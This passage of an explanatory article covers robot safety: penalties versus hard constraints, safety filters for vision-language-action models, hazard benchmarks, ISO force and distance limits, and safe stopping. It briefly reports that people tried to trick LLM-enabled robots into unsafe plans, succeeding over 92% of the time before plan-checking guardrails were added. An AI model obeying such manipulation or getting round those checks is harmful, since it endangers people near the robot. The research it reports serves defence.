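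Uncertainty weakens the penalty further. If the person may have moved away by the time the robot arrives, a planner that works with averages multiplies the penalty by the chance that they are still there. At 30 seconds per metre, even an 80% chance of coming too close reduces the 6-second penalty to 4.8 seconds, so the planner would take the shortcut to save 5 seconds. A hard constraint would rule out the shortcut as long as the person might still be there.

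A very large penalty can spoil a policy that learns by trial and error. In *SafeDojo* (2026), from Peking University and other institutions, a simulated robot arm finished one task without a collision in 38% of runs after training with a starting penalty weight of 0.1, in 58% with 0.2, and in 26% with 0.6.

The software can also adjust the penalty during training. *SafeDojo*'s method predicts how likely each attempted movement is to cause a collision and updates the weight after each round:

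new weight = old weight + 0.05·(average predicted risk − 0.2).

If the average risk is 0.6, the weight rises by 0.02. If the average is below 0.2, the weight falls, though never below zero. An earlier method, SafeVLA, also trains a policy to do its task within a safety budget, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains. Such budgets limit only the average risk, so a policy can stay within one by taking very little risk on most attempts and a lot on a few.

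*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that these soft penalties often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its training method estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm. While it can, the policy learns to pursue the task, but near the point where harm becomes unavoidable, it learns only to get back to safety. Across five sets of tests, this cut the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA. The estimate is also learned, so it can be wrong.

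### When two safe commands add up to a crash

Some robots mix a person's commands with those of their own software. Suppose an obstacle 60 centimetres wide is straight ahead. The person aims to pass one metre to the left of its centre, and the software one metre to the right. Either path is safe, but an equal mix of the two leads straight into the obstacle. If the software's share of the mixture is α, the robot aims for a point 2α − 1 metres to the right of centre, so it hits the obstacle whenever α is between 0.35 and 0.65, even if the robot has no width.

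Checking the two commands separately can't prevent this. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the limit after the two commands are mixed. Its software, BarrierIK, calculates the joint angles a robot arm needs to reach the mixed target and allows only solutions that keep the arm clear of obstacles. The paper compares BarrierIK with two otherwise identical versions, one that added a penalty for coming close to obstacles and one that didn't take obstacles into account.

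In a simulated test without a human operator, the arm had to reach through the openings of a shelf along a path deliberately planned to clip the edges of the frame. The arm averaged 44 collisions per run when the software ignored obstacles, 19 with the penalty and 17 with the enforced limit. Among slowly moving obstacles, the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1, respectively. The limit didn't clearly reduce the number of collisions compared with the penalty, but it made them shorter and shallower. It also made the arm move less smoothly.

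BarrierIK's hard constraint did not prevent every collision that the arm could have avoided. BarrierIK calculates movements in small steps and approximates the limit at each one, so the arm can briefly cross the limit between steps. It also ignores how fast obstacles are moving.

Guler and colleagues then had ten people use a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers to pick up three cubes among obstacles and put them in a basket. Each person tried all three versions, with and without automatic guidance mixed into their steering. About 80% of attempts succeeded in most conditions. Guidance tended to cause more collisions when the software ignored obstacles or only penalised closeness to them. The limit reduced that problem, but people had the fewest collisions when they steered with the limit on and no guidance.

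Some participants liked having no help, and others preferred guidance with the enforced limit. The study had only ten participants, and none of the differences in their workload ratings was statistically significant.

### Safety filters and safety training

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's next movements. These models learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they can be unreliable in situations the recordings don't cover.

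*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety filter to such a model without retraining it. Another AI model identifies the object in the scene that the arm is most likely to hit. The software then locates this object with depth cameras and encloses it and the robot's hand in separate egg-shaped volumes. Before each movement, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's that keeps the two volumes apart.

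The researchers also built a simulated test, SafeLIBERO, which puts everyday objects in the way of 16 tabletop tasks. In 1,600 runs, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. The robot completed more tasks with the filter, 67.5% instead of 57.8%, because collisions often ruined the task, for instance by knocking something over in front of the object the robot had to pick up.

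That filter protects only the hand. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a filter that covers the whole arm and any object it holds, and tested it on SafeLIBERO with stricter collision detection. *SafeDojo* used the same benchmark to compare training methods with Hu and colleagues' filter, but started from a different model, which had already learned from collision-free demonstrations. The table shows both comparisons, but the *SafeDojo* figures cover only the runs with obstacles near the target object.

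| Source and method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues: no filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: hand-only filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: whole-arm filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| *SafeDojo*: collision-free demonstrations only | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| *SafeDojo*: the same, plus hand-only filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
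| *SafeDojo*: SafeVLA training | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| *SafeDojo*: its own training | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

The filters prevented the most collisions in both comparisons, but they affected the tasks very differently. The model that Wilkinson and colleagues used hit something in three-quarters of its runs, so preventing collisions saved many tasks from failure. *SafeDojo*'s starting model collided much less often, so the filter had fewer failures to prevent and perhaps more successful runs to disrupt. The *SafeDojo* team also compared its own method with a rival's, and may have tuned its own more carefully.

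A robot may have a high share of collision-free runs only because it does very little. On one *SafeDojo* task, putting a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it, the robot with the filter never hit an obstacle and never finished. The last column is therefore the fairest single measure when a failed task does no harm. If a collision could injure someone, the first column matters more, and the whole-arm filter's 8.8% collision rate is much better than the hand-only filter's 27%.

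*SafeDojo* also tested real robot arms on five tasks with a box in the way, ten times each. Its method completed 70% of runs without touching the box, compared with 16% for the filter. One policy trained to complete tasks, without any safety limit, finished 66% of its runs but only 22% without touching the box.

The benefit is clearer for robots that drive through buildings. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of these robots usually let them slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so a collision hardly affects their score. When a collision stopped the robot instead, adding a guard that anticipated collisions reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% in five navigation programs and raised their success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points.

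Training on more safe examples may not make a filter unnecessary. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. In a test that required moving around a human hand holding an unfamiliar object, training the best model on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 cut its collision rate only from 12.7% to 10.0%. A conventional planner that knew the exact position of everything had no collisions and completed 87% of the runs, compared with the model's 51%.

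### Off the practised path

When a filter steers an arm round an obstacle, the arm may end up in a position the policy wasn't trained to work from. Hu and colleagues saw this when their filter lifted the arm higher than it had been in the training data. The arm avoided the obstacle, but then moved erratically and failed to return to its task.

One remedy is to have the filter slow or stop the arm along its original path, so that the arm never reaches an unfamiliar position. This works if the obstacle moves away, but if a box stays in the way, the arm waits in front of it indefinitely, like the guide-robot user in the safety trap.

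Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, changed the demonstrations instead. People recording demonstrations usually repeat roughly the same direct movement. Huang and colleagues recorded some that curved or passed to the left or right, without increasing the total number. The policy could then finish the task from more positions, including some that a filter might push the robot into. On a real arm with an obstacle in its way, this raised the share of tasks completed safely from 0% to as much as 90%. The people recording the demonstrations didn't need to know where the obstacle would be, as long as they varied the path in the directions a filter might push the robot.

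The training and the filter therefore do different jobs here. The filter prevents the collision, and the varied examples help the robot finish afterwards.

### Obstacles the filter doesn't see

Hu and colleagues proved that the robot's hand will never hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and the egg-shaped volumes fully enclose both the object and the hand. In their tests, the software sometimes picked the wrong object, misjudged the object's position or underestimated its size. These errors caused most of the remaining collisions. In some others, another part of the arm hit something.

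Wilkinson and colleagues avoided having to choose one object by treating every occupied space as an obstacle. Their filter still can't protect an object hidden from all the cameras, and a held object may slip in the gripper and stick out further than the software allows for. The filter can also register part of the robot's arm as an obstacle and steer the arm away from it, so the researchers had to remove the arm from the map. They also had to remove the object the robot was supposed to pick up, because the filter would otherwise have kept the gripper away from it.

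When obstacles move, the robot's map of them lags behind. On the real robot, Wilkinson and colleagues updated the map 40 times a second, so it could be 25 milliseconds old, not counting the time the cameras and software needed. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 4 centimetres in that time. Their arm completed two tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, but an obstacle that moves fast enough can still hit it.

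Learning the filter from examples doesn't remove these errors. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that enforce limits written in ordinary language. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high in two of the tasks when the filters located obstacles from camera images instead of receiving their exact positions.

### Harmful tasks without a collision

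Putting a power bank on a tray takes nearly the same movement as putting it on a hot cooktop. A filter that checks only for collisions would allow both.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of tasks like this, one harmless and one dangerous, and trained four models on only the harmless ones. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. A clumsy robot can therefore look safe just because it fails at the dangerous tasks too. To allow for this, the researchers also recorded whether each robot had reached the point where harm was nearly unavoidable, even if it then dropped the object.

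They tried two remedies. The first, adding examples of refusals to the training, helped less when the harmful task looked or sounded like the harmless one, because the models had learned to react to surface features. The second was a separate model that checked the scene and the instruction and made the robot hold still if the task seemed dangerous, but it also missed some dangerous tasks. Cui and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in two models built for robots. One rejected 80% of openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap, while the other rejected 56% and 36%, respectively.

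Engineers can also put written rules, sometimes called a constitution, into the instructions that a model receives before each task. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that automatically revising one set of rules raised a model's score on a test of safety judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. These rules influence the model's choices but don't force it to comply. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes a separate program that checks a robot's plans against such rules. When people tried to trick the robot, the checks cut the share of unsafe plans it carried out from over 92% to below 3%.

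The separate program seems much stronger, but the two studies measured different things. The program also depends on a language model to work out what the rules mean in a particular room, so it too can misjudge a situation.

### Distance and force limits in factories

Factories use simpler limits that can apply whichever policy controls the robot. Separation monitoring measures the distance to people and slows or stops the robot before anyone can reach it. The required distance is the sum of how far the person and the robot can each move before the robot stops, plus an allowance for measurement error.

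Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.10 metres added for measurement error, the robot must start to stop when the person is 0.99 metres away. If the arm moves twice as fast and brakes equally hard, the distance grows to about 2 metres. A robot in a narrow aisle would then stop almost every time someone walked past.

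Force limits allow contact but restrict how hard it can be. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how ISO turns pain measurements into a speed limit. Researchers in Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the force at which pain began. ISO allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates a brief impact better than steady pressure.

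The calculation treats the skin and flesh as a spring with stiffness k between the robot and the body part. If their effective masses are m₁ and m₂, the energy that goes into the spring in a collision at speed v is ½·m·v², where

m = m₁·m₂/(m₁ + m₂).

A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(k·m).

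Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a free hand weighing 0.6 kilograms. If the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre and the force limit for a brief impact is 280 newtons, the robot may move at up to 1.4 metres per second. If the hand is resting against a table, it can't move away, and the speed limit falls to about 0.3 metres per second. The robot could also keep pressing on the hand, so the 140-newton limit for steady pressure applies as well, which would reduce the speed limit to 0.16 metres per second.

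A small or sharp contact area lowers the limit further because it concentrates the force. The measurements are of pain in healthy adults, so they don't show exactly when injury begins or how much force a child or frail person could tolerate.

A speed limit that always applies still works when the robot fails to detect a person. Separation monitoring lets the robot work faster while nobody is near, but doesn't protect anyone it fails to detect. A robot can use both, moving fast when the area is empty and staying within the force limits once a person comes close.

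ISO revised its standard for installing industrial robots, ISO 10218-2, in 2025. According to Zanella and colleagues, the revision adopted the existing force limits unchanged but now applies the term "collaborative" only to particular applications, not to robots themselves. A lightweight arm that is safe when it hands over a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife, so the company that installs it has to assess the tool and the task as well as the arm.

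From January 2027, the EU's machinery regulation will also set rules for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space. If a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale. Makers therefore have a reason to use the learned policy for the task and enforce the limits with conventional software.

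### When stopping is the danger

A hard constraint can leave the robot with no permitted movement, and most designs then stop it. Stopping is usually safe for an arm moving an empty gripper above a table. But an arm that stops with a kettle of boiling water tilted keeps pouring. An arm that has pinned someone against a wall may hold them there if its brakes lock. If an emergency stop cuts the power to a suction gripper, the gripper can drop its load on a person below.

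Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes the same point about robots that lose permission to continue in the middle of an action. Engineers should decide in advance how the robot can safely end each action, then test this by withdrawing permission at random moments. With the kettle, the robot should tilt it upright before stopping. A gripper can use a spring to stay closed without power. If an arm has trapped someone, people need to be able to release it or push it back by hand. Chen and colleagues' safety check makes the robot hold still, which is more likely to be harmless because the check is meant to act before the robot reaches the dangerous stage.

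A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall. To stop walking without toppling, it has to step ahead of its centre of mass. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and it is walking at 1 metre per second, the foot has to land about 0.3 metres ahead. A safety filter that blocked this step because of an obstacle would make the robot fall.

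A falling robot can do much more harm than the bump that the force limits allow. A 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases up to 530 joules when it falls, while the 10-kilogram arm carries about 9 joules at its speed limit of 1.4 metres per second. A falling robot can also hit people well beyond where its feet stop. If a robot 1.7 metres tall also needs the 0.99 metres calculated for the arm, a safe distance is about 2.7 metres.

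ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. A sensible emergency stop for these robots would end the task immediately, keep the balancing software running until the robot had crouched or sat down, and then cut the power. That takes longer than an ordinary emergency stop and depends on the software and motors still working, so people nearby would need to be far enough away to be safe if the robot fell anyway.
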